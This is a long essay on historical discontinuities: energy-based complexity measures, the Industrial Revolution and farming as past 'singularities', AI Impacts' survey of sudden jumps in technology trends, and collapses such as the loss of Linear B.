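The physicist Eric Chaisson sees superhuman intelligence as one more step in a long rise in complexity. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities* (2012), he measures that rise by how much energy flows through each kilogram of a system every second. The rate is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram for the Sun, 2 for a human body, 15 for a human brain and 50 for society as a whole. Among human societies, it rises from about 3 for hunter-gatherers to 10 for early farmers and 200 for the most developed countries today.

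Chaisson's measure of complexity has risen throughout cosmic history, faster in biological evolution than among stars and galaxies, and faster still in human culture. He counts the formation of stars, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and the birth of language as earlier singularities, and thinks a technological one is near. Within each kind of system, the measure often rises steeply and then levels off. Modis expects complexity to decline after that, while Chaisson expects it to keep growing, but more slowly. Chaisson considers the data too weak to show whether machines will displace people.

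Chaisson's method removes the need to decide what counts as a milestone, though he still has to choose which objects represent each era. It also produces some odd results. Birds score higher than people, and a Boeing 747, at 2,700 watts per kilogram, scores 180 times as high as a brain. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* objects that more energy doesn't necessarily mean more complexity, and that the measure ignores the efficiency of systems like the human brain, which needs only about 20 watts.

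Chaisson's measure would be a poor guide to when machine intelligence might transform human life, because it can fall while computers become far cheaper and more widespread. In his figures, it rose from 6 watts per kilogram for ENIAC, a room-sized machine of the 1940s, to 32 for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s, then fell to 28 for a MacBook that roughly matched early supercomputers in speed.

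## Farming and industry as past singularities

Lists of milestones treat dozens of events as equally important, but writers who think that history has already had a singularity usually point to just two, the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Archaeologists and economic historians know enough about both to judge how abrupt they were.

### A singularity that ended in 1918

In a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that the singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the Industrial Revolution, or "the long nineteenth century", and says it was over by the end of 1918. His evidence is that six things people expect of a future singularity had already come true:

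- Technology grew exponentially but unpredictably, so that even geniuses failed at long-range forecasts.
- Human life changed in massive and disorienting ways, including its ecology, mentality and social organisation.
- Age-old limits of space and time disappeared.
- People embraced the fusion of humanity and machines.
- Vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control arose, namely markets and bureaucracies.
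- Those systems kept expanding and drew in more and more of the world.

The economist Brad DeLong, whose income estimates Hanson used, took up the argument in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013). He relies mainly on changes in work and need. For most of history, typical people farmed, herded, spun, dug and built by hand. In the richest places today, few people do this work, and they mostly do it by controlling machines. The rest teach, nurse, entertain, do research or manage one another, and there is enough food, clothing and shelter for everyone. DeLong adds that the economy changed too slowly to drive the history of any single century until about 1750, and has driven history since. He considers the transformation incomplete, because at least a quarter of the world's people in 2013 still lived much as their pre-industrial ancestors had.

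Nearly all the changes in both accounts are changes in kind. Only Shalizi's first item mentions a growth rate, and none of the six requires a curve that reaches infinity. The case also fails Vinge's test, since Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies calculate ceaselessly but aren't intelligent in the way people are. The checklist's lack of thresholds is a bigger weakness. The century after 1918, which brought air travel, computers and far larger bureaucracies, could meet the same six criteria. Growth figures give a stricter test of how abrupt the change was.

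### From sudden takeoff to slow growth

In 1962 the economic historians Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole concluded that British output per head began to rise much faster after about 1785. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley sharply lowered their estimates of growth in the 1980s. Crafts found that Deane and Cole had used an unsuitable price index to adjust for inflation. Harley found that older figures for industrial production gave too much weight to the industries that machines had transformed.

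*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) compares estimates of British economic growth. Output per head rose by 87% between 1760 and 1831 in Deane and Cole's figures, but by only about 29% in Crafts's. Crafts put its growth at 0.31% a year between 1700 and 1760 and 0.35% between 1780 and 1801, which is hardly a break. Historians agree on the size of the economy in about 1850, so slower growth before then means that Britain started out richer. Total output in 1760 must have been about 60% larger than Deane and Cole supposed.

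New machines could transform an industry while barely affecting the growth of the whole economy. Wrigley cites an example by the economic historian Joel Mokyr, in which a modern sector makes up 10% of the economy and grows at 4% a year, while the rest grows at 1%. At first, the whole economy grows at only 1.3% a year. The modern sector takes 74 years to become as large as the traditional one, and even then the whole economy grows at only 2.5%.

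In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2017) fitted a series of steady growth rates to annual estimates of output per person from 1270 to 1913. The last column of the table shows how much each rate would add to output per person over a sixty-year life.

| Period | Trend growth per year | 95% range | Gain over sixty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1663 | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% | 2% |
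| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% | 65% |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% | 18% |
| After 1822 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% | 85% |

Growth sped up twice, the first time a century before the factories. It then slowed by two-thirds, so anyone in 1707 who expected the recent pace to continue would have been wrong for more than a hundred years. The Black Death instead caused a one-time rise in output per person. It killed almost half the population and left output per person about 40% higher, but the trend growth rate was 0.03% both before and after.

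The narrow ranges in the table don't account for uncertainty about the break dates. Crafts and Mills chose those dates by eye, guided by the written history that accompanied the data, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. When they used a smoothing method that lets the growth rate drift, the uncertainty was so large that no difference between periods was statistically significant. In a 2013 analysis that Crafts and Mills cite, Greasley and colleagues allowed for two breaks in the same history and put them at 1582 and 1853.

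### Wages, plague and productivity

Another way to date the start of growth is to use wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for medieval England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, assumed, as Kremer had, that wages fall when a growing population crowds a fixed supply of land:

log of wages = constant + log of productivity − α × log of population

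Here α measures how strongly crowding lowers wages. Given α, any wage change not explained by population counts as a change in productivity.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α from the Black Death, which cut the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a 1351 law was meant to hold wages down. Their estimate was 0.70, which means that halving the population raises wages by about 62%.

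England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, then recovered. By 1630 both population and wages were almost exactly back to their 1300 levels, which could not have happened if productivity had risen much in between. Later in the seventeenth century, wages rose above what the earlier relationship between population and wages predicts.

Bouscasse and colleagues used the data to estimate the date of one break in growth between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, but their simplest model gave only a 60% chance that the break came before 1640 and 73% that it came before 1680. They did not estimate the date of a second break, but set it at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution. Their results therefore show how much growth changed around 1810, but are not evidence that it changed in that year.

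| Model | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | 1600 to about 1810 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Capital added | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Capital added, and land becomes less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

They prefer the last version, which gives 95% ranges of 1–4% for the middle period and 3–8% for the final one. Before steam power, most energy came from people, draught animals and firewood, all of which needed land. As coal replaced these sources, population growth depressed wages less, so the model can explain rising wages with less productivity growth. In this version, the growth rate of productivity rose two-and-a-half-fold, compared with almost fivefold in the simplest model. They acknowledge that whether to call the switch to coal higher productivity or a change in the economy's structure depends on how detailed a model one wants.

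All three versions assume that employers paid workers the value of what they added to output. "Productivity" here also includes the effects of trade, institutions and colonial exploitation. An earlier series by the economic historian Gregory Clark implied that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Part of the difference between the two estimates comes from an error in Clark's best-known version. Bouscasse and colleagues' main finding, that growth began around 1600, holds when they use other wage series or population estimates, or allow for people working more days a year.

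### Growth that failed to stop

The switch to coal began early. Coal provided about a tenth of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560, half in 1700, nearly four-fifths in 1800 and 92% in 1850. Total energy use grew 28-fold between 1560 and 1850.

Wrigley argues that coal at first kept the economy growing rather than making it grow faster. It removed a limit that would otherwise have stopped growth, as had happened in the Netherlands. The Dutch economy stopped growing towards the end of the seventeenth century, even though it had free markets, productive farms and large cities. By the 1670s only about 40% of Dutch workers were in agriculture, a share that England reached around 1800.

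According to Wrigley, all the plants in Britain could capture at most as much energy each year as about 40 million tons of coal contain, and much of that energy was unavailable for human use. British mines produced 287 million tons in 1913. He also cites an estimate that burning one ton of coal a year frees a hectare of land that would otherwise grow firewood. By that measure, the 20 million tons that Britain mined each year in the early nineteenth century replaced a forest about as large as the island.

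If Wrigley is right, whether the Industrial Revolution was a discontinuity depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. The decades around 1800 look ordinary if the trend is steady growth, but they are a large and widening departure from the S-curve that the Dutch had followed. Wrigley also points out that Britain's population was growing at up to 1.7% a year in the early nineteenth century, which in any earlier period would probably have made people poorer.

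### Farming spread at a kilometre a year

The change to farming was far slower. People in the Middle East were growing wild cereals by about 9500 BCE. Wild wheat scatters its seeds when ripe, whereas domesticated wheat holds them until someone threshes it. Charred grains from archaeological sites show that this difference took well over a thousand years to develop, although field experiments had suggested that repeated harvesting and sowing could produce it within about two centuries. Farming then spread across Europe at an average of about a kilometre a year, reaching Greece by around 6500 BCE and Britain around 4000 BCE.

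But for some people the change was sudden. Ancient DNA shows that migrants brought farming to most of Europe, and that local foragers mostly did not invent or copy it. A band of foragers might have seen the change within a generation, when strangers with crops and cattle settled nearby.

People also took up farming independently in China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes, eastern North America and parts of Africa. They did so within several thousand years of one another, after modern humans had lived for more than 200,000 years without farming. So many separate origins suggest that farming became likely once conditions were right and did not depend on one lucky discovery. These cases are not fully independent, though, because they all followed the shift to a warmer and steadier climate at the end of the last ice age. Farming was also not inevitable everywhere, since much of California supported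 dense populations of foragers for thousands of years without food crops.

Industrialisation started only once and spread largely by imitation, so there are no other independent cases from which to judge how likely it was. The Dutch case suggests that a rich commercial economy could easily have stalled without industrialising.

Farming fed many more people on the same land, but it did not clearly make them healthier. In many regions, the skeletons of early farmers are shorter than those of earlier foragers, with more tooth decay and more signs of infection or poor diet. Researchers disagree about how much illness this implies, partly because a disease marks the bones only if the person survives it for long enough. Farming also took a long time to affect world population. In Kremer's figures, population rose only from 4 million to 7 million between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, then to 170 million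 by the year 1. These figures are rough, but they put the break in population growth thousands of years after the first crops.

In England, too, the early gains mostly supported a larger population. Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 even though productivity was rising. Friedrich Engels blamed capitalists for taking the gains, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth. Under either explanation, a forecaster who knew that a great transition was coming could not have concluded that ordinary people would soon be better off.

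### The same tests for both

| Test | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt within a lifetime | No, except where migrants arrived | Not in national output before the 1820s, but yes in some towns and industries |
| Abrupt on a scale of millennia | Only against the whole human past | Yes |
| Change in kind | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible | For the world, yes; some groups gave it up | So far |
| Visible to people at the time | Probably only locally | In parts, but not as a whole |

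A change in kind is the only test for a singularity that farming and industry both pass without qualification. Farming changed where people lived, what they ate and how they organised their societies, and industry changed all three again. On a chart of the past 10,000 years, the shift to industry looks abrupt and the shift to farming looks gradual. Farming looks abrupt only on a chart that covers a few hundred thousand years.

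Farming and industry are hard to reverse for different reasons. Some farmers returned to foraging, including the ancestors of the Moriori, who settled the Chatham Islands in the South Pacific, where their tropical crops would not grow. The world as a whole could not go back, because foraging had supported only a few million people. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, argues that industrial growth is hard to reverse because it rests on knowledge, which a society can hardly unlearn once many people have it and it is in print. Growth based on trade and better markets, by contrast, often ended in war or plunder. Mokyr's evidence is that the disasters after 1914 did not lower long-run world growth, whereas the Thirty Years' War set Germany back badly. This is a good reason to expect industrial knowledge to last, although two centuries is a short record.

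### What the economists of the time expected

Farming began thousands of years before writing, so nobody at the time could have left a written account of it as a turning point. The Industrial Revolution is a better test of whether people notice a transition, because some of the most capable economists in history lived through it, and they expected growth to end.

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a country could acquire its "full complement of riches" and then advance no further. He thought Holland was close to that point because its low interest rates suggested that good investments were running out. The Dutch government could borrow at 2%, while the British government paid 3%. Malthus's theory of population, published in 1798, implied that lasting gains in income were unlikely. In 1817 David Ricardo wrote that the laws of nature had limited what land could produce, so wages and profits must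 eventually fall. Within a few years of Ricardo's book, British growth rose to the fastest trend rate that Crafts and Mills found.

These economists had not overlooked the evidence. Crafts estimates that output per head grew by just 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1780, when Smith was writing. Their theory also fitted earlier economies, including the Dutch one, fairly well. It failed because it treated land as essential to all production while coal was making land less important. In 1960, just before an acceleration ended, von Foerster and colleagues made the opposite mistake by projecting that it would continue.

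Other observers did notice that something unusual was happening. John Aikin, who wrote about the Manchester area in 1795, said the country's future progress was "beyond the reach of calculation". The poet Robert Southey complained in 1812 of a tremendous change over the previous forty years. According to the Open University, a writer named Combe was already calling the changes in manufacturing across Great Britain a "revolution". But such remarks mostly concerned cotton and other manufactures, and few diarists of the period showed much interest in industrialisation. Mokyr notes that an observer in 1775 would have said that steam power was nothing new and that its effect so far was minimal. By then, steam engines had been pumping water for more than sixty years.

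Even the most attentive observer would not have noticed the growth break quickly. Ten years after the trend changed in 1822, output per person would have been only about 8% higher than under the old trend. A few good or bad harvests could hide a difference of that size, and there were no official figures for national output.

### What a forecaster can take from two cases

Farming and industry show that human life can change in kind and that long-run growth can speed up enormously afterwards. A forecast that rules out another such change is therefore overconfident. But two cases are weak evidence of how likely one is in any given century. Counting two transitions over the last 12,000 years gives a chance of about 1.7% per century, while counting them over 300,000 years gives less than 0.1%, and neither period is obviously the right one to use.

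Farming and industry also cannot show that transitions come at ever shorter intervals, because there is only one interval between them. Some writers add the emergence of language or human culture as a third case. This gives a second interval, but nobody can date its start to within tens of thousands of years. Hanson's estimates of how fast the next growth mode would be depend on similarly few cases.

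Forecasters should also count the transitions that might have happened but did not. Dutch growth levelled off, England's late seventeenth-century growth slowed sharply after 1707, and China's growth under the Song dynasty ended with invasions. Counting only farming and industry makes an acceleration in growth look like a more reliable sign of a coming transition than it was.

Britain's growth rate gave little warning, but its energy supply gave more. Coal already provided half of England's energy in 1700, more than a century before the economy moved to its fastest growth trend. Asking what limited growth, and whether anything was removing that limit, would have given a useful clue but not proof, because the Dutch had also found a substitute for firewood, in peat. Their peat stored thousands of years of plant growth, compared with millions in Britain's coal.

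## Measuring sudden jumps in single technologies

Farming and industry are too few cases to show how often trends break, but there are many more records of single technologies. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts searched these records for technologies that had jumped ahead of their earlier trends, to learn how likely AI was to do the same.

### Ninety suggestions, ten events

Researchers at AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions, some from Facebook and Quora and some in response to a cash reward for good examples. They also searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. For each case they investigated, they chose one or more measures with usable data and calculated the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the earlier trend.

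For example, the longest bridge span in the world grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, or about 12.4 feet a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York raised the record by another 1,651 feet. At the old rate, that increase would have taken about 134 years instead of two, so the bridge was 132 years ahead of the trend.

AI Impacts examined 38 measures in 21 areas of technology. It found 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them of at least 100 years. Only 63 events caused these jumps, because one event can affect several measures. Eighteen measures had no jump of ten years or more. Ten events caused jumps of over 100 years that the researchers also judged to be clear departures from an established trend.

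| Event | Measure | Years ahead, according to AI Impacts | Years ahead of an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BCE | Tallest structure | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | 400 | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | 200 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | 12 |
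| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | 60 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | 101 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | 54 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 | 28 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | 33 |

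For seven of the ten, AI Impacts compared the event with a straight-line trend. The last column uses the same data but assumes steady percentage growth, which brings five of the ten jumps below 100 years. Research on more than 30 kinds of technology has found that performance usually improves exponentially, with random variation. Katja Grace (2020), who summarised the project's results, expected further checking to add or remove no more than three of the ten. That may be true of correcting errors in the data, but changing the baseline has a larger effect.

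### What a "year of progress" measures

Measuring jumps in years of progress at the previous rate makes it possible to compare technologies as different as bridges and bombs, but it measures how surprising an advance was rather than its absolute size. In 1569 the spire of Beauvais Cathedral became the tallest structure standing, at 153 metres, two metres taller than the previous tallest. This counts as a jump of 138 years, because the long-run trend was little more than a centimetre a year. In 1957 scientists shot pellets into space that travelled over 600 times as far from the Earth as any earlier object. This counts as a jump of only 35 years, because rockets had been improving so fast.

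Measuring jumps in years of progress therefore makes large ones rare in any fast-moving field. A measure that grows at 2% a year must increase about sevenfold to gain 100 years at once, while one that grows at 40% a year, as some AI measures do, must increase by a factor of about 400 trillion.

For quantities that fall as technology improves, the choice of baseline can have the opposite effect. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* examines the time needed to travel round the world. The first record set by aeroplane, in 1931, was 11 years ahead of a straight-line trend, and Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was only one year ahead. If each halving of the time counts as equal progress, the jumps become 40.5 and 27.5 years. The straight line, which makes the first human spaceflight look ordinary, would soon have reached negative travel times.

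### Nuclear weapons

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match the explosion of one kilogram of each. Early gunpowder, from about the year 800, scored 0.5, and the best explosive of 1942 scored 1.85, so the score doubled about every 600 years. The "Fat Man" bomb of 1945 scored about 4,500, more than eleven further doublings, or nearly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

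The new nuclear bombs were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it replaced, or $111,000 with development costs included. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive, while the others cover whole weapons. Still, someone tracking explosive power per dollar might have seen no jump in the 1940s. The cost later fell to perhaps $400 a ton for weapons the United States was planning in 2013.

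In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) explains the large jump in power partly by the energy in nuclear reactions, which release roughly a hundred thousand times as much per kilogram as chemical ones. But a better physical principle isn't enough by itself to produce a large jump. Jet-powered cars could in principle go much faster than cars with piston engines, but the first jet cars to break the speed record did so by only a little. Inventors can often start with a poor version of a new technology and improve it. Grace suggests that a nuclear bomb had no poor version, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to get going.

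A reader replied that weak nuclear weapons are possible. A bomb made from impure plutonium can "fizzle", and the American Davy Crockett had the power of only about ten tons of TNT. But even its warhead was hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The minimum amount of material may therefore matter less than the gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions.

Grace doubts that spending was the main cause of the jump, although the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Physicists only began to think such a bomb was plausible in about 1939, and the American government started funding it almost at once. The prospect of a huge jump may have attracted the money, and the war made the government willing to spend more to get the bomb sooner.

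### The first transatlantic telegraph

Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message across the Atlantic was by steamship, which took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* measures the average speed of a 140-character message. By this measure, the first cable was about 30 times as fast as a ship.

The result depends on the length of the message. Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, and President Buchanan's 149-word reply took ten, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). At the speed of the Queen's message, a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. The cable had carried only about 400 messages when one engineer tried a higher voltage, which destroyed the insulation.

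AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a measure that accounts for both how much information a system can carry and how far. It found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. According to a note added in 2023, the page contains uncorrected errors, but they probably don't affect this conclusion.

Part of the jump in message speed also comes from measuring only messages sent across the Atlantic. Telegraphs already worked on land, so a measure of the fastest messages anywhere would have risen earlier. AI Impacts had expected a narrow measure to make a jump more likely. A merchant in London or New York might reasonably have cared about transatlantic speed, but a forecaster who wanted to know how quickly telegraphs were improving would have learned more from the lines on land.

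### The *Great Eastern*

The engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refuelling. It was 211 metres long and about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. Its iron hull made this size possible, since the largest wooden warships of the time were already straining under their own length.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) lacked a long record for all ships, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships instead. This is reasonable because three years before the *Great Eastern*'s launch in 1858, the world's largest ship was only slightly bigger than the largest warship. The *Great Eastern*'s lead of about 400 years shrinks to at most about 11 years on a hyperbolic trend, because the hyperbola that fits warship tonnage reaches infinity in about 1869. The same limit applies to any ship launched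 in 1858, whatever its size.

Sempere puts the jump at 41 years, because no longer ship appeared until 1899. This differs from AI Impacts' figure partly because length grows much more slowly than volume. Sempere also measured how long the record lasted, while AI Impacts measured how long the gain would have taken at the earlier rate. These methods can give very different results when progress speeds up afterwards. The 41-year figure would have been more useful to someone deciding whether to build a rival ship, but someone judging in 1857 whether such a ship was likely could use only the earlier trend.

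The ship was a commercial failure. Too few people wanted to travel to the Far East, so its owners put it on the Atlantic route, where other ships were faster. Its first American venture earned $120,000 instead of the expected $700,000. In 1864 they sold it to a company that used it to lay cables, including the second transatlantic telegraph cable. Grace can find little reason why the ship was built except that Brunel thought it was a good idea. A single determined engineer may be able to push a measure decades ahead of its trend if nobody else has wanted to push it that far.

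### Penicillin

AI Impacts expected that penicillin might have caused a sudden improvement in the treatment of syphilis, one of its main early uses. But US deaths from syphilis show no jump of more than ten years between 1916 and 2015, and neither do recorded cases between 1941 and 2008. Deaths fell steeply around the time penicillin arrived, but they fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used it widely.

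Penicillin also seems to have been not much more effective against syphilis than the arsenic compound it replaced, provided that patients completed their treatment. The arsenic compound was terrible to take, so penicillin's greatest benefit may have been making treatment much easier to bear. AI Impacts therefore looked at the overall burden of treatment, including side effects, but could find no numbers. Its rough impression was that this burden had already been falling fast. Not long before, doctors had been treating syphilis with mercury, and some had treated it by deliberately infecting patients with malaria.

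This is fairly good evidence that penicillin did not cause a sudden change in deaths from syphilis. It isn't evidence about penicillin's overall effect, because the drug also treated many other infections, some of which had no good earlier remedy.

### What makes a jump likely

A new physical principle helps explain the jump made by the nuclear bomb, and perhaps the one made by the superconductor of 1987, which belonged to a new family of ceramics. Physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin, and the new one worked at over 90. But basic physics doesn't reliably produce jumps. AI Impacts found no jump in the energy of particle accelerators equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

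Thresholds explain some other cases better. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, a speed that the fastest ocean liners reached in about 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. But early aeroplanes could fly only short distances, so their progress didn't count towards the speed of Atlantic crossings until John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919. By then aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the liners, so steady gains in speed and range produced a sudden jump in crossing speed.

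The first intercontinental missile had to meet an even stricter threshold, because a missile that coasts for most of its flight must reach about 7,000 knots to cross even the shortest stretch of the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft that had carried a payload across flew at under 300 knots. Grace argues that anyone following the range of rockets could have predicted this jump, since they could have seen that rockets would eventually cross an ocean and that the first to do so would be far faster than any aeroplane.

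Large sums of money can also cause a jump, especially if nobody had previously thought the goal worth the cost. Germany's Paris Gun of 1918 fired shells 25 miles into the air to reach Paris, 75 miles away. Such a gun may have been possible for some time, but it carried a small payload, wore out its barrels quickly and could hit nothing smaller than a city. The German army wanted it mainly to frighten Parisians.

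This fits a broader pattern in the results. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress may be smoothest on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and find many small ones. AI Impacts distinguished features of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well it does its job, such as how much cotton a worker can gin in a day.

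| Kind of measure | Number examined | Jumps of at least 10 years per measure | Jumps of at least 100 years per measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The difference is large but rests on little evidence. There are only six measures of product performance, and about half of all the jumps come from ship sizes and the heights of structures. AI Impacts measured heights in four overlapping ways, so the Pyramid of Djoser counts three times.

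Jumps also tended to occur when the rate of progress changed. Fifteen of the 38 measures had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but if it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow. There are clear exceptions. The height of pyramids grew rapidly for a century, but then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

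### How often to expect one

Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32%, had at least one clear jump of over 100 years. AI Impacts treats this figure as a loose upper limit on the chance that another technology will have one, because its researchers chose cases that looked sudden. They could also choose a measure after they knew what had happened, and few people in 1850 would have picked the speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic as a trend to follow. But some records are short and may have missed jumps.

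The average measure had a clear jump of over 100 years about once every thousand years, or a chance of about 0.1% a year. This average gives equal weight to a record of less than eighty years for superconductors and one of about 12,000 years for structures. Pooling the years of all the records gives a rate of only about 0.02% a year, even counting jumps of every size, because a few records include thousands of early years with hardly any data. A rate per year is therefore a poor guide unless the records cover similar periods.

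Choosing technologies without regard to how suddenly they developed would give a better estimate. One later study took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and classified 12 of them as having had a big jump, based mostly on their encyclopedia entries. It assumed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four out of 50, or 8%. A third may be slightly low, because AI Impacts had also examined seven of the technologies that the later study considered likely to have had a big jump, and its data confirmed three. The list is also not a random sample, since technologies that changed suddenly may be more likely to become famous.

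Large jumps in technology are thus uncommon but not extremely rare. A reasonable starting estimate is that a technology chosen in advance has about a 10% chance of a large jump over its whole history, though a figure several times higher or lower would also fit the evidence. The chance that at least one of many technologies will jump is far greater. If a thousand unrelated measures each had a 0.1% chance of jumping per year, there would be an average of one jump per year. Forecasting a jump in a specific measure is therefore a much stronger claim than forecasting that some measure will jump.

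There is little evidence that jumps are becoming more frequent. Most happened after 1800, but data from before then are much worse, and the rate has not clearly risen since. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused clear jumps of at least ten years, seven happened before 1960. This is only weak evidence of a slowdown, because faster trends make it harder for any advance to be many years ahead of the trend.

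### Jumps that changed little, and changes without a jump

The size of a technical jump is a poor guide to its effect on society. The first transatlantic telegraph was further ahead of its trend than the second, but it failed within weeks, while the second began a lasting service. The Paris Gun sent an object higher than any before it but made little difference to the war. Nuclear weapons were both a huge jump and a turning point in international politics.

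American cotton production was already growing extremely fast before Eli Whitney's cotton gin appeared in 1793, and it continued on much the same path afterwards, although many people credit the gin with transforming the industry. People went on using other methods of ginning for at least sixty years. Grace's impression is that an invention's fame is only loosely related to the size of the jump it produced.

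A technology can also develop gradually in one place and arrive suddenly in another. Western engineers had been improving steamships for decades when an American squadron brought them into Edo Bay in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within 15 years the Tokugawa government, which had ruled for over two centuries, had fallen. Steam power was not the only cause, but no one could have foreseen such a break from a graph of Western ship speeds. A forecaster would have needed to ask which countries had steamships, which did not, and when they would meet.

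## Retrograde developments: losses, collapses and stalls

AI Impacts was looking for sudden progress, so every jump it found is upward. Many of its measures could not have fallen, because they track the best result ever achieved. For example, Concorde set the airliner record from New York to London in February 1996, at just under three hours, and the record still stands. Concorde's owners retired it in 2003, and the same trip now takes about seven hours. A chart of the record is therefore flat after 1996, even though the speed passengers can buy has dropped back to about its 1960 level.

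Such a drop is a retrograde development, the loss or reversal of a capability, output or social complexity already attained. There is no settled term for this. Archaeologists speak of collapse, which the anthropologist Joseph Tainter defines in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) as rapid, excluding slow decline. Writers on the singularity use looser terms. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Damien Broderick describes Sandberg's inflexion point as where progress slows "and starts to ebb". Sandberg's own later list mentions only the slowing, which is much milder than a reversal.

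### Direction and speed

Of the four boxes below, only fast decline is both a discontinuity and a retrograde development, because discontinuities can also be advances and retrograde developments can also be slow.

| | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | Explosive energy per weight, 1945 | Writing in Greece, about 1200 BCE; supersonic passenger flights, 2003 |
| Gradual | Farming's spread across Europe, about 6500 to 4000 BCE | Bone tools in Tasmania, about 8,000 to 3,500 years ago |

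People often confuse a loss with a slowdown because both fall short of the old trend. Suppose a quantity stands at 100 and has been growing by 2% a year.

| Growth per year from now on | Kind of change | Level after 50 years | Shortfall against the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 269 | None |
| 1% | Slowdown | 164 | 39% |
| 0% | Stall | 100 | 63% |
| −1% | Reversal | 61 | 78% |

Only a reversal leaves people with less than they had. World population growth has slowed since the 1960s, but the population will not shrink until it passes its predicted peak.

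Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev (2022), in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, forecast a slowdown of this milder kind. They fit a hyperbola to 40,000 years of technological change, with a singularity in the early twenty-second century, but expect progress to depart from the curve. They expect ageing populations to speed up technological progress after the 2030s, then slow it from late in this century. David LePoire, in *Tickling the Dragon’s Tail of Complexity*, thinks a slowdown could even be welcome, since it would give people time to test new technology and repair the problems it causes.

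A stall can end quickly, so even decades of flat prices may not predict the next decade. In his 2007 talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge complained that launching a kilogram into low orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000, as it had in 1980. Three years later SpaceX first flew its Falcon 9 rocket, whose list price soon worked out to less than $3,000 a kilogram.

### Four centuries without writing

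Around 1200 BCE, several states in the eastern Mediterranean fell within about fifty years. The Hittites abandoned their capital in Anatolia, and the Syrian port of Ugarit and the palaces of mainland Greece burned. Officials in those palaces had kept accounts in Linear B, a script with signs for syllables and for goods such as wheat and chariots. Linear B disappeared after the fires, and Greeks left almost no writing until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet in about 800 BCE or somewhat later.

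Linear B could be lost completely because so few people could write it. Nearly all the surviving tablets are inventories written by a small group of palace scribes, and once the palaces were gone, nobody needed inventories. Nobody could read the script again until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

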